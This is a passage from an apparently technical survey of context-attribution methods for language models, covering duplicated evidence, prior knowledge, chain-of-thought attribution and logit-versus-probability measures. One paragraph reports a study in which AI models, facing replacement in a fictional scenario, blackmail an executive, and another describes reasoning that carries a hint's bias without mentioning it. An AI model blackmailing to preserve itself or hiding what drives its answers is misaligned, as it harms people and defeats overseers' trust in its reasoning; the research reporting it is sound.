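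Yuan and colleagues measured how repeated evidence affects attribution by covering facts with gray boxes and asking the questions again. Each input had six pages and included a copy of the marked evidence. Across four models, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct when the boxes hid only the marked evidence, but only 20% to 53% did when the boxes hid every known copy. For 41% to 56% of the answers, hiding only the marked evidence would have made it seem unnecessary, although the model failed once every known copy was hidden. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 such answers. In some cases the fact was still visible somewhere after the boxes were added, which would make the measured effect too small.

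On the same inputs, ContextCite divided the credit among the copies. The marked passage's average rank fell from 2.7 without copies to 13.0 with them, and it received about a third as much credit. All the copies together received about as much credit as a single passage does when it has no copies, so the total was about right, but a reader looking at the top of the list would probably miss the evidence.

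When several passages state the same fact, Yuan and colleagues distinguish whether a given passage is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which copy the model read. Removing one passage shows whether that passage is necessary, and removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact. No combination of removals shows which copy the model read, because the outcomes would be the same whichever one it was.

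### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers have long dealt with the same problem, which is called overdetermination. The but-for test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example in which lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Neither passes the but-for test, so the fire seems to have no cause. Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of zero for the same reason.

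In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl address this by testing whether the answer would depend on A if the rest of the situation were different. If B were absent, deleting A would change the greedy answer from "1932" to "1937", so A is a cause of the answer, and B is a cause by the same argument. Further conditions rule out changes to the situation that would make almost anything a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 revision only allows other variables to be held at the values they actually had. B was in the prompt, so it can't be removed when testing A, and A alone doesn't count as a cause. Instead, A and B together are the cause and each is only part of it, which fits the fact that deleting both changes the answer.

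Chockler and Halpern quantify this in *Responsibility and Blame*, where they define an event's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$. Here $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. Removing B is the one change needed for the answer to depend on A, so A's degree is 1/2. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. The eleven voters' degrees add up to more than one, so they aren't shares of the victory. Shapley values would give each voter a 1/11 share.

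Preemption is a harder case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, yet most people would say that her throw, not Billy's, was the cause. Similarly, a language model might copy the year from A and use B only when A is missing, or it might use both whenever both are present. The margins in all four prompts could be identical either way.

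Halpern and Pearl separate Suzy from Billy by adding variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Which throw counts as the cause then depends on the variables in the causal model. They regard this as a strength, because people can then argue about which model describes the situation best. For documents A and B, the extra variables would have to describe signals inside the network, where backup components can create the same problem again. Deletion scores can therefore show that the prompt contained a spare copy of the fact without showing which one it was.

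### A measure designed for redundancy

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a measure called RISE (Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation), which is meant to stop repeated text from collecting extra credit. It starts from the conditional mutual information between a source $C_i$ and the model's output $\hat{T}$, given all the other sources:

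$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i}), \qquad \text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon}.$$

The quantity $\Delta_i$ measures how much, on average, learning what $C_i$ contains reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the other sources. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

If documents A and B are always identical, A adds nothing once B is known, and vice versa, so RISE gives both a score of zero, as leave-one-out does. Sengupta and colleagues state this result, but it conflicts with their example of two people who give a traveler the same directions to a café. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none, but the formula gives identical sources the same score. They also claim that adding redundant text leaves the original sources' scores unchanged, but adding an exact copy of A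 would reduce A's score to zero.

Conditioning each document's score on the documents before it would credit only the first copy. But A would then get the credit only because it comes first in the prompt, and swapping the documents would swap their scores.

The zeros also depend on which prompts the average covers. Suppose it covers the four prompts from the bridge example, all equally common. Whether A is present determines which year greedy decoding gives when B is missing, which is one bit of information, but has no effect when B is present. The average is half a bit for each document, so RISE would split the credit equally between them.

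The experiments don't show that RISE handles duplicates better than leave-one-out. In a test of the small model GPT-2 on 30 prompts with overlapping passages, the two methods had identical results on both reported measures. A separate test measured how far each method splits credit across duplicates, where lower is better. Attention weights scored 0.29, RISE 0.50 and a deletion method 0.73. However, elsewhere the paper gives RISE between 0.06 and 0.10 on what appears to be the same measure.

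The paper also defines a score for a group of sources, which seems more useful. Scoring A and B as one group would recover their joint effect, if someone has first worked out that they repeat each other. Yuan and colleagues tried to automate that step by having a model write down the fact, search for other passages that might contain it and check each one. In whole documents, the search found only about 55% of the pages with copies. But in the six-page inputs, hiding the passages it found closed 78% of the gap between hiding the marked evidence and hiding every known copy.

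### A copy in the weights

Now suppose the model learned in training when the bridge opened, and the margin is 2 even without any documents. Every prompt then gives the same margin, so leave-one-out, joint removal, Shapley values and the linear fit all give zero. The weights in effect hold another copy of the fact, which no change to the prompt can delete.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents so that the models would already know the material. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and compared the attributions before and after training. Without any context, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had learned much of what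 they needed to answer the questions.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages. Three passages, labeled "in-weight", come from the documents used in the extra training. The other three, labeled "in-context", come from a collection left out of that training. For each question, a search using the question and its correct answer found ten candidates in each collection, and GPT-4o picked the three most relevant from each. GPT-4o then joined the shuffled passages into a readable document, with markers showing where each part came from.

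Trinh and colleagues tested four methods. ContextCite and AttriBoT delete parts of the context, as the previous section describes. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most promising pieces, scoring each by the effect of deleting it or of supplying it alone. TokenShapley computes Shapley-style values from the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the answer and those for each part of the context.

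To measure consistency, they used rank-biased overlap to compare each method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training. This measure gives most weight to agreement near the top and equals 1 for identical rankings.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
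| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

With this setting, two random rankings of six passages would score a little over 0.3, so several of these figures are close to chance.

They also tested whether the scores could show which passages the model had already learned. They kept only the questions that a model, without context, got wrong before the extra training and right after it. For each method, they labeled a passage as already known if its score showed little effect. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B, where guessing gives 0.5. On the two smaller models, no other cutoff would have helped, because the scores for known and unknown passages overlapped almost completely.

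### Should a known fact keep its score?

Trinh and colleagues interpret the low consistency as a failure of the methods. They assume that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact, so its score should not change.

A defender of deletion scores can reply that the passage's causal influence has fallen. Before the extra training, removing the local history would have lowered the margin by 3, and afterward it would lower it by 0. A method that still reported 3 would be wrong about the effect of removing it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated low scores for supporting sources that the model doesn't need, and described them as unintuitive but consistent with contributive attribution. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence that knowledge weakens the influence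 of context. It compared questions about real, familiar entities with questions about invented ones. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, context had significantly less influence on answers about the familiar entities for 73 of 122 open questions and 61 of 122 closed ones. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, which probably knew little about either group, showed no significant difference.

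The reply also means that a low consistency figure can't show that a method is wrong, because even a method that measures influence perfectly could get one. If the extra training pushed the three learned passages below the other three without changing anything else, and the original ranking mixed the two groups at random, the overlap would be only a little over 0.5. If the model instead no longer needed any passage, all six scores would be close to zero and their order would be mostly noise, which would bring the overlap down to about 0.3. Both cases are plausible here. Extra training on unrelated text would have been a useful control, since it would show how much the rankings change when the model learns nothing relevant.

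The separation test has a similar weakness. It uses only questions the model can answer without any passage, so removing an "in-context" passage may have as little effect as removing an "in-weight" one. The labels record which collection a passage came from, and a passage from the left-out collection may repeat a fact the model learned from the other collection. Still, the result establishes that nobody should use a deletion score to infer where the model learned a fact.

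Trinh and colleagues have a stronger case when they separate the influence of a passage's text from the influence of the knowledge it carries. It is reasonable to ask whether the answer depends on the fact, wherever the model got it. Answering that requires removing the fact from both the prompt and the weights. Their set-up comes close to allowing this, because the original model can stand in for one that never learned the fact. In the bridge example, the original model without the document has a margin of −1 and the retrained model with it has a margin of 2, so the fact raises the margin by 3. This is the combined effect of having the fact in the prompt and the weights, so it is no reason to attribute the whole increase to the document.

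They also worry about systems that discard passages with low scores. In their example, a passage correctly says that a command works in version 1 of a software library, but gets a low score because the model already knew this. A user who wants to check the answer needs that passage because it supports the answer. This is a good reason to keep it, but it is a matter for corroborative attribution.

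The defender can't conclude that the model ignored the document either. The model may have copied the year from the local history, with the year stored in its weights as a backup, which would be preemption. The false-date test that Abbas and colleagues used can show whether the model would take the year from the document, even when deleting the document changes nothing. The test works less well for two documents that agree, because changing only A makes it contradict B, and the model may handle contradiction differently from agreement.

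### Tests built on the same deletions

Trinh and colleagues also criticize the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. Both metrics rely on deletion, which Trinh and colleagues argue favors methods that also rely on deletion.

Their results mostly fit this argument. On three datasets and three models, ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine comparisons, between 0.77 and 0.97. TokenShapley, which doesn't delete anything, scored between 0.11 and 0.56. AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in all six comparisons on the Qwen models, but ContextCite had a larger drop than AttriBoT in all three on Llama-3-8B. No method can score higher than exact leave-one-out on that metric, so AttriBoT's approximations or some difference in the set-up must explain the exception.

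Whether this is circular depends on what ContextCite's scores are supposed to show. If they are supposed to predict what happens when someone deletes sources, new deletions are the right test, and TokenShapley fails it. If they are supposed to show which sources the model used, the test is circular, because a fact that is repeated or that the model already knows has little effect on either the score or the metric used to check it.

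As an alternative, Trinh and colleagues measure whether the model still chooses the correct answer. They calculate what share of the accuracy gained from the context remains when the model sees only the top passages, and what share is lost when those passages are removed. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages recovered the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it, so the other three must have supplied much of the same information. These measures use accuracy instead of probability but still rely on deleting passages, so they have the same difficulty with repeated facts. The overall score combines them with the consistency figure, which favors methods that fit the premise that scores should stay the same.

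Deletion can also bias the choice of test questions. The benchmark DocAttriBench masks each part of a page in turn and labels as evidence the part whose removal makes the answer least probable. It then filters out ambiguous cases. Among the questions Yuan and colleagues checked, the benchmark had kept 68% of those whose facts appeared only once, but 37% of those whose facts were repeated. They had no record of the filtering, so they could not confirm that it caused the difference. If it did, the benchmark leaves out many of the questions on which deletion methods are most likely to fail.

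## Answers that come after written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer. Suppose a model with the local history in its prompt writes "The document says 1932" and then gives the year. If we delete the document but keep that sentence, the model can still copy the year from its reasoning.

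Suppose the margin of "1932" over "1937" is 5 with the document, and deleting the document but keeping the reasoning lowers it to 4.8. If the model also has to write new reasoning without the document, it finds no date and guesses, and the margin falls to −1. The document's direct effect, with the reasoning held fixed, is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and its total effect is 5 − (−1) = 6.

A causal graph of this example has arrows from the document to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and directly from the document to the answer. The question and the model's weights affect both the reasoning and the answer. Keeping the reasoning fixed cuts the arrow from the document to the reasoning, so the deletion can affect the answer only through the direct arrow.

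The remaining 5.8 is the effect of swapping the old reasoning for the new after the document has been removed. If the document were still in the prompt, the same swap might lower the margin by only 3, because the model could still get the year from the document. So the effect attributed to the reasoning depends on whether the document is in the prompt.

Leave-one-out can give a small or a large score here, depending on which tokens the software scores. Scoring only the final answer gives the direct effect. Scoring the whole output would also count the fall in the probability of "The document says 1932", which is an unlikely sentence when no document says so. The local history would then get a large score, but that score would measure how likely the model is to write the same text again. The score could be just as large if the model still reached 1932 through different reasoning without the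 local history.

### Scoring a fixed trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score every step of the reasoning separately. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt into units $x_1, \ldots, x_S$ and the output into units $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, which are usually sentences. It models the average log-probability per token of each output unit with the equation

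$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t.$$

$|y_t|$ is the number of tokens in the unit, and $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if software has deleted it. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the influence of a prompt unit on step $t$, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the influence of an earlier step, $\gamma_t$ is an intercept and $u_t$ is an error term. In the bridge example, the local history would have a large coefficient for the sentence that copies the year and a small one for the answer, and that sentence would have a large coefficient for the answer.

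The default version deletes each unit once and scores the remaining text. Each run gives the log-probabilities of all the later steps, so the method needs $S+T$ runs rather than one for every pair of a unit and a later step. A regression, with an optional penalty like ContextCite's, then estimates the coefficients. Without the penalty, the regression can fit single deletions exactly, so each coefficient is a leave-one-out score. The regression adds information only when the software also deletes several units together. Adding as many deletions of random pairs of units as there were single deletions doubled the computation and improved the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by less than 1%.

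Wei and colleagues tested the rankings on four reasoning models and five datasets. For each step, they deleted up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the falling log-probability. The closest competitor, a masking method from the earlier paper *Thought Anchors*, measures changes in the whole next-token distribution. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 231.0 against the masking method's 195.6 for one model, and 166.6 against 161.3 for another. AttriCoT scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where it scored 291.7 against 292.4, a gap well within the margin of error.

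Like the tests of ContextCite, this test favors a method built on the same deletions that the test uses. It also keeps the later text fixed, so it can't show what the model would have written after a deletion.

### Following influence from step to step

AttriCoT's coefficients show links between pairs of units, so a user who wants one score for the local history has to combine them. CAGE (Walker and Ewetz, 2025, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*) combines such links by following influence along every path from the prompt to the answer. It starts with scores from any existing attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the influences on each generated token or sentence to sum to one.

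Suppose the copied sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from the local history and 0.1 from the question. The answer gets 0.85 from the copied sentence, 0.05 directly from the local history and 0.1 directly from the question. The local history's total share is then 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.815, and the question's is 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.185. A method that counts only direct links would rank the question above the local history.

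With all the direct shares in a matrix $A$, the shares along paths of every length are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends because influence can only run forward through the text. This calculation is cheap, so most of the cost comes from applying the original method to the generated sentences as well as to the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested it on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured what fraction of the relevant sentences received close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this fraction in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For a deletion method on Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.262 to 0.437. They also deleted the top-ranked prompt sentences and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE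 did better in all 80 of these comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%.

The equal-shares test assumes that every relevant sentence matters equally, which favors methods that spread credit along many paths. The deletion results are stronger evidence that CAGE finds prompt sentences that direct links miss. But both tests concern rankings or shares, and a large share doesn't necessarily mean a large effect.

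Setting negative scores to zero also loses information. If a document leads the model to write a sentence doubting 1932, and that sentence makes "1932" less likely, CAGE leaves this effect out of the document's score. Walker and Ewetz removed negative scores because they made the totals unstable, and they report that keeping them made the explanations worse.

Multiplying shares can give the wrong attribution even when every influence is positive. Suppose the model writes "The town council's history gives 1932" in its reasoning, taking the phrase "town council's history" from document A and the year from document B. Document A strongly affects the sentence, and the sentence strongly affects the answer, so CAGE credits A. But without A, the model might have written "A history gives 1932" and given the same answer.

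### Writing the reasoning again

To measure the total effect of a change, researchers have to make the model regenerate everything after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for single sentences of reasoning in *Thought Anchors*. They sampled 100 continuations from just before each sentence and 100 from just after it, then compared the distributions of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Of the continuations that started before the sentence, they used only those whose replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original.

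Their 20 traces came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model working on hard math problems, and averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of that length needs about 14,400 continuations, or some 30 million new tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. For the same trace and a short question, AttriCoT would need roughly 150 scoring runs and would not generate any new text.

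The extra computation shows how a sentence affects the answer the model eventually reaches, rather than the answer it would give immediately. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first. Continuations from after that sentence were far more likely to reach the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after each sentence missed this effect, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the traces, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects on the final answer than sentences that recalled facts or did arithmetic.

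The masking method in *Thought Anchors* blocks attention to one sentence while keeping the text fixed, and is meant to measure direct effects. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the resampled effects of one sentence on another, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some of the disagreement must come from sampling noise and from the unusual inputs that masking creates. Still, ranking sentences by direct effect seems to be a poor substitute for ranking them by total effect.

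Removing "The document says 1932" from the reasoning and resampling may change little if the local history is still in the prompt, because the model can read the document again and write the same thing a sentence later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample again whenever the removed content returns. They count the rounds needed to eliminate it, then measure its effect using only continuations in which it never returns.

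They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. All the traces they studied, which came from four models, ended in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence barely affected the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects.

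But choosing continuations by what they leave out can bias the result. A continuation that never mentions 1932 may have reached another year even without the deletion, which would make the deleted sentence look more important than it was. Because this bias would probably make effects look larger, it is more of a problem for the large effects of planning sentences than for the small effects of self-preservation sentences.

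Macar and colleagues also tested how a hint in the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

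The reasoning therefore carried a bias toward the hinted answer even though it never mentioned the hint. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the hint from the effect of the chosen text, because any reasoning that ends at B will tend to lead a model toward B. Reasoning that reached B without a hint would have been a useful comparison. For document attribution, the result means that searching the reasoning for a mention of a document, or a phrase copied from it, can miss the document's influence.

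In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose names suggested different genders and ethnicities. In a regression, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect across eight resumes. This estimate is based on correlations, so it is weaker evidence that the names affected the decision through the reasoning than results from copying the reasoning into a new prompt.

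### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

This leaves open whether a particular answer used the reasoning before it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced tests that cut the reasoning short or add mistakes to it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, show how much the result depends on what happens to the later steps. They replaced one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain and measured how much the log-probability of the original answer fell, either after the model wrote a new continuation or with the later steps unchanged. They also measured the fall after removing the step and everything after it.

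| Model and problem set | New continuation | Later steps kept | Step and later text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 0.54 | 0.36 | 1.93 |

Swaroop and colleagues expect a new continuation to give the higher score because the model can then follow the false step to another answer. But on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, a new continuation gave Mistral-7B the lower score, probably because the model corrected the error when it was free to write new steps. So a step's total effect can be smaller than its direct effect.

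LIFT also trains models to depend more on their reasoning, using examples in which the false step disrupted the answer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's score with a new continuation rose from 0.58 to 1.33, while its accuracy fell from 90% to 87%. Mistral-7B's score rose from 1.16 to 1.71, but its accuracy fell from 50% to 41%. A higher score isn't always desirable, because a model that detects an irrelevant step and recovers from it scores low. The scores may also be too low for models that use their reasoning. Macar and colleagues found that sentences the model itself produced at that point affected decisions much more than handwritten sentences or sentences from other traces, which had almost no effect.

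Other researchers change the model's internal state instead of its text. In activation patching, software runs the model on two inputs and overwrites some of the internal vectors in one run with those from the other. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took vectors from a prompt without reasoning and put them at the positions of the reasoning in a prompt that had it. They measured the fall in the answer's log-probability, $\Delta_{\text{reasoning}}$. As a control, they patched an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning and averaged the fall over several draws, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$. Apart from small adjustments for numerical stability, their CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

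$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}}.$$

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the index is 0.5. On 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for a small Phi model. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, scored 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that some models answer without using their written reasoning, and that training for reasoning may matter more than size.

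The control is sensible because overwriting any part of a model's state can do damage, but it means that an index of zero doesn't show that the answer was independent of the reasoning. If patching the reasoning and patching random positions each lowered the log-probability by 3, the index would be zero even though the reasoning mattered a great deal. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues add that a model may copy information from the reasoning to other positions in an early layer, so that patching the reasoning in later layers has no effect.

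The prompts weaken the conclusion further. For StrategyQA, the "reasoning" was facts and other material supplied with the dataset, not text the model had written. The index was almost always near zero for ten questions about common misconceptions, but those prompts contained no reasoning after "Let's think step by step." On 20 GSM8K problems with full written solutions, the index ranged from 0 to 0.87 and was zero for five problems, but the model was DialoGPT-large, which is built for dialogue. These results don't establish that current reasoning models ignore what they write.

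The results also depend on which positions the software patches. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traced the influence of a suggestion in the prompt to the question and to filler tokens in the response, such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching these positions recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of that influence as patching the same number of random positions. A test that examines only meaningful words could therefore miss some of the influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches every token of the reasoning for a similar reason, which takes computation in proportion to the reasoning's length.

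Patching can also move information into a run that has no reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) transferred the internal state of a single reasoning token into a direct attempt at the same GSM8K question. This sometimes led to the correct answer, even when the original reasoning had failed. In those cases, the state contained enough information to solve the problem, but the model that wrote the reasoning had not used it.

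Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested what a direct answer and an answer after reasoning have in common. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a residual-stream vector into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They found the features active at the answer position in both the direct run and the reasoning run, then removed them from the direct run. This greatly lowered the answer's probability, while removing the same number of random features outside the shared set had almost no effect.

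The amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median causal effect. For most of the five models, the effect was strongest in the middle to late layers, and removing the shared features from the run with reasoning lowered the answer's probability by a similar amount.

Wang and colleagues treat a large effect as evidence of faithful reasoning, but the features they removed may not have come from the reasoning. The question alone could activate the same features in both runs, and removing them would then lower the answer's probability in both. Wang and colleagues also used only cases where the two answers agreed, to avoid mixing faithfulness with gains in accuracy. This leaves out the cases where writing the reasoning changed the answer, where its influence is easiest to see.

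## From a change in logits to a change in the answer

Most of the methods so far remove or edit part of the context and measure how much a score changes. A reader usually wants to know whether the model would have given a different answer, and a large change in the score doesn't always mean it would.

Suppose again that "1932" and "1937" are the only candidates, this time for two prompts about the bridge. Removing the local history lowers the margin of "1932" over "1937" from 6 to 2 in the first prompt, and from 0.5 to −0.5 in the second.

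| Effect of removing the document | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in margin | 4 | 1 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Fall in probability | 0.12 (from 0.998 to 0.881) | 0.24 (from 0.622 to 0.378) |
| Greedy answer | stays "1932" | changes to "1937" |

The document matters four times as much in the first prompt as in the second when measured by margin, but the ratio is reversed when measured by log-probability. The greedy answer changes only in the second prompt, where the two years were almost tied to begin with.

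In practice, answers also change more easily when the top two options are close. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and rotated the order of the options. Within a typical model and benchmark, the gap between the top two options in the original order predicted which answers would change, with an AUC of 0.85. The study reordered the options but didn't remove any text, and it leaves open whether the model's uncertainty causes the changes.

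### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding changes a one-token answer $y$ only when some other token overtakes it. The quantity to watch is therefore the margin over the strongest rival,

$$\ell_y - \max_{v \neq y} \ell_v,$$

which turns negative when $y$ loses the lead. A margin over "1937" alone could stay positive while "1941" takes over.

For a longer answer, greedy decoding produces the same text again only if every token of the old answer is still the most probable one given the tokens before it. One run of fixed-answer scoring can check this and find the first token at which the new text would differ. The change in total log-probability doesn't show whether the text would change. If removing a document lowers the probability of each of twenty tokens from 0.9 to 0.7, the total falls by 5.0 but the text stays the same. If removing it instead lowers the probability of a single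 token from 0.505 to 0.495 and another token becomes more probable, the total falls by only 0.02 but the text changes.

Sampling has no such threshold. Removing the document raises the chance of "1937" from 0.2% to 12% in the first prompt and from 38% to 62% in the second, so it affects sampled answers in both. If the software uses the same random number with and without the document, and lists the tokens in the same order, the change in probability is the share of draws in which the answer changes, about 12% in the first prompt and 24% in the second.

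These figures depend on the sampler's settings. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the document changes the probability of "1932" by 0.02 in the first prompt and 0.46 in the second. At a temperature of 2, the change is larger in the first prompt, at 0.22, than in the second, at 0.12. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, stopping once their probabilities reach a set total. With a total of 0.85, the sampler never picks "1937" in the first prompt, because "1932" alone has a probability of at least 0.88 with or without the document.

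The sampler's effect can also be small. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studied how models choose a number from a range and separated the model's own probabilities from the sampler's effect. Nucleus sampling with a cumulative probability cutoff of 0.95 added a median of only 0.035 to the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, so the uneven choices came mostly from the model.

### Probabilities close to 0 or 1

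With two candidates, a small change in the margin changes the answer's log-probability by $1-p$ times as much and its probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, where $p$ is the answer's probability. When $p$ is near 1, both barely change. At a margin of 6, for example, both factors are about 0.0025. When $p$ is near 0, the probability still barely changes, but the log-probability changes almost as much as the margin. At $p = 0.01$, the factors are about 0.01 for probability and 0.99 for log-probability.

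Log-probability can therefore exaggerate effects on unlikely answers. If a removal lowers an answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log-probability falls by 4.6, far more than in either bridge prompt, even though it affects fewer than one sampled answer in a hundred.

For a one-token answer with two candidates, all three measures rank the documents in a single prompt the same way, because they all start from the same margin. The rankings can differ when an answer has several tokens. Suppose an answer names the bridge and gives the year. Removing one document lowers the margin of the name from 6 to 2, and removing another lowers the margin of the year from 0.5 to −0.5. Summing the margins ranks the first document higher, while summing the log-probabilities ranks the second higher.

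Saturated probabilities may be common in chat models. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, a pilot on one small model, Kang (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct pairs of yes-or-no questions. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model gave nearly all the probability to one of the two permitted answers. In such cases, removing part of the context could move the logit margin by several units and barely change the probability.

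### The choice of rival

A margin explains why the model wrote one answer rather than another, so its causes depend on which other answer we compare it with. Suppose the prompt also contains the instruction "If the documents disagree, give your best estimate", and the model might refuse to give a year. For simplicity, we treat the refusal as one token.

| Removed | Logit of "1932" | Logit of "1937" | Logit of refusal | Fall in margin over "1937" | Fall in margin over refusal |
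|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 5 | 4 | | |
| Local history | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Instruction | 7 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The local history explains why the model wrote 1932 rather than 1937, and the instruction has no effect on that choice. But the instruction is the main reason the model gave a year. The log-odds of "1932" against both alternatives combined fall by 2.8 without the local history and by 2.7 without the instruction, so the two look equally important even though they affect different choices.

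Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to the words in a prompt. For a target token $t$ and a rival $f$, which they call the foil, their contrastive erasure score for an input token $x_i$ is

$$\left[q(t \mid x) - q(t \mid x_{\neg i})\right] - \left[q(f \mid x) - q(f \mid x_{\neg i})\right],$$

where $q$ is the model's output and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input with that token's vector set to zero. If $q$ is the logit, this is the fall in the margin, and any shift common to all logits cancels.

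In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient-based explanation gives most of the credit to "from", which needs a verb ending in "-ing" here but fits many such verbs. The credit goes to "dog" when the foil is "crying" and to "stop" when the foil is "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested the explanations on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the grammatical choice, such as a subject that requires a plural verb. Contrastive explanations generally identified that word more reliably than ordinary ones. They also asked ten graduate students to predict which of two words GPT-2 preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% with ordinary erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. These gains are small, and an explanation can help people predict the model's choice without being faithful to the model.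 The arithmetic is a stronger reason for choosing a rival, since it doesn't depend on the model.

The rival could be the second most probable answer, the answer the model gives after the removal, or a refusal. It's best to choose it before looking at the scores, because someone who chooses it afterward can often find one that makes a favored document look important.

### One claim in several wordings

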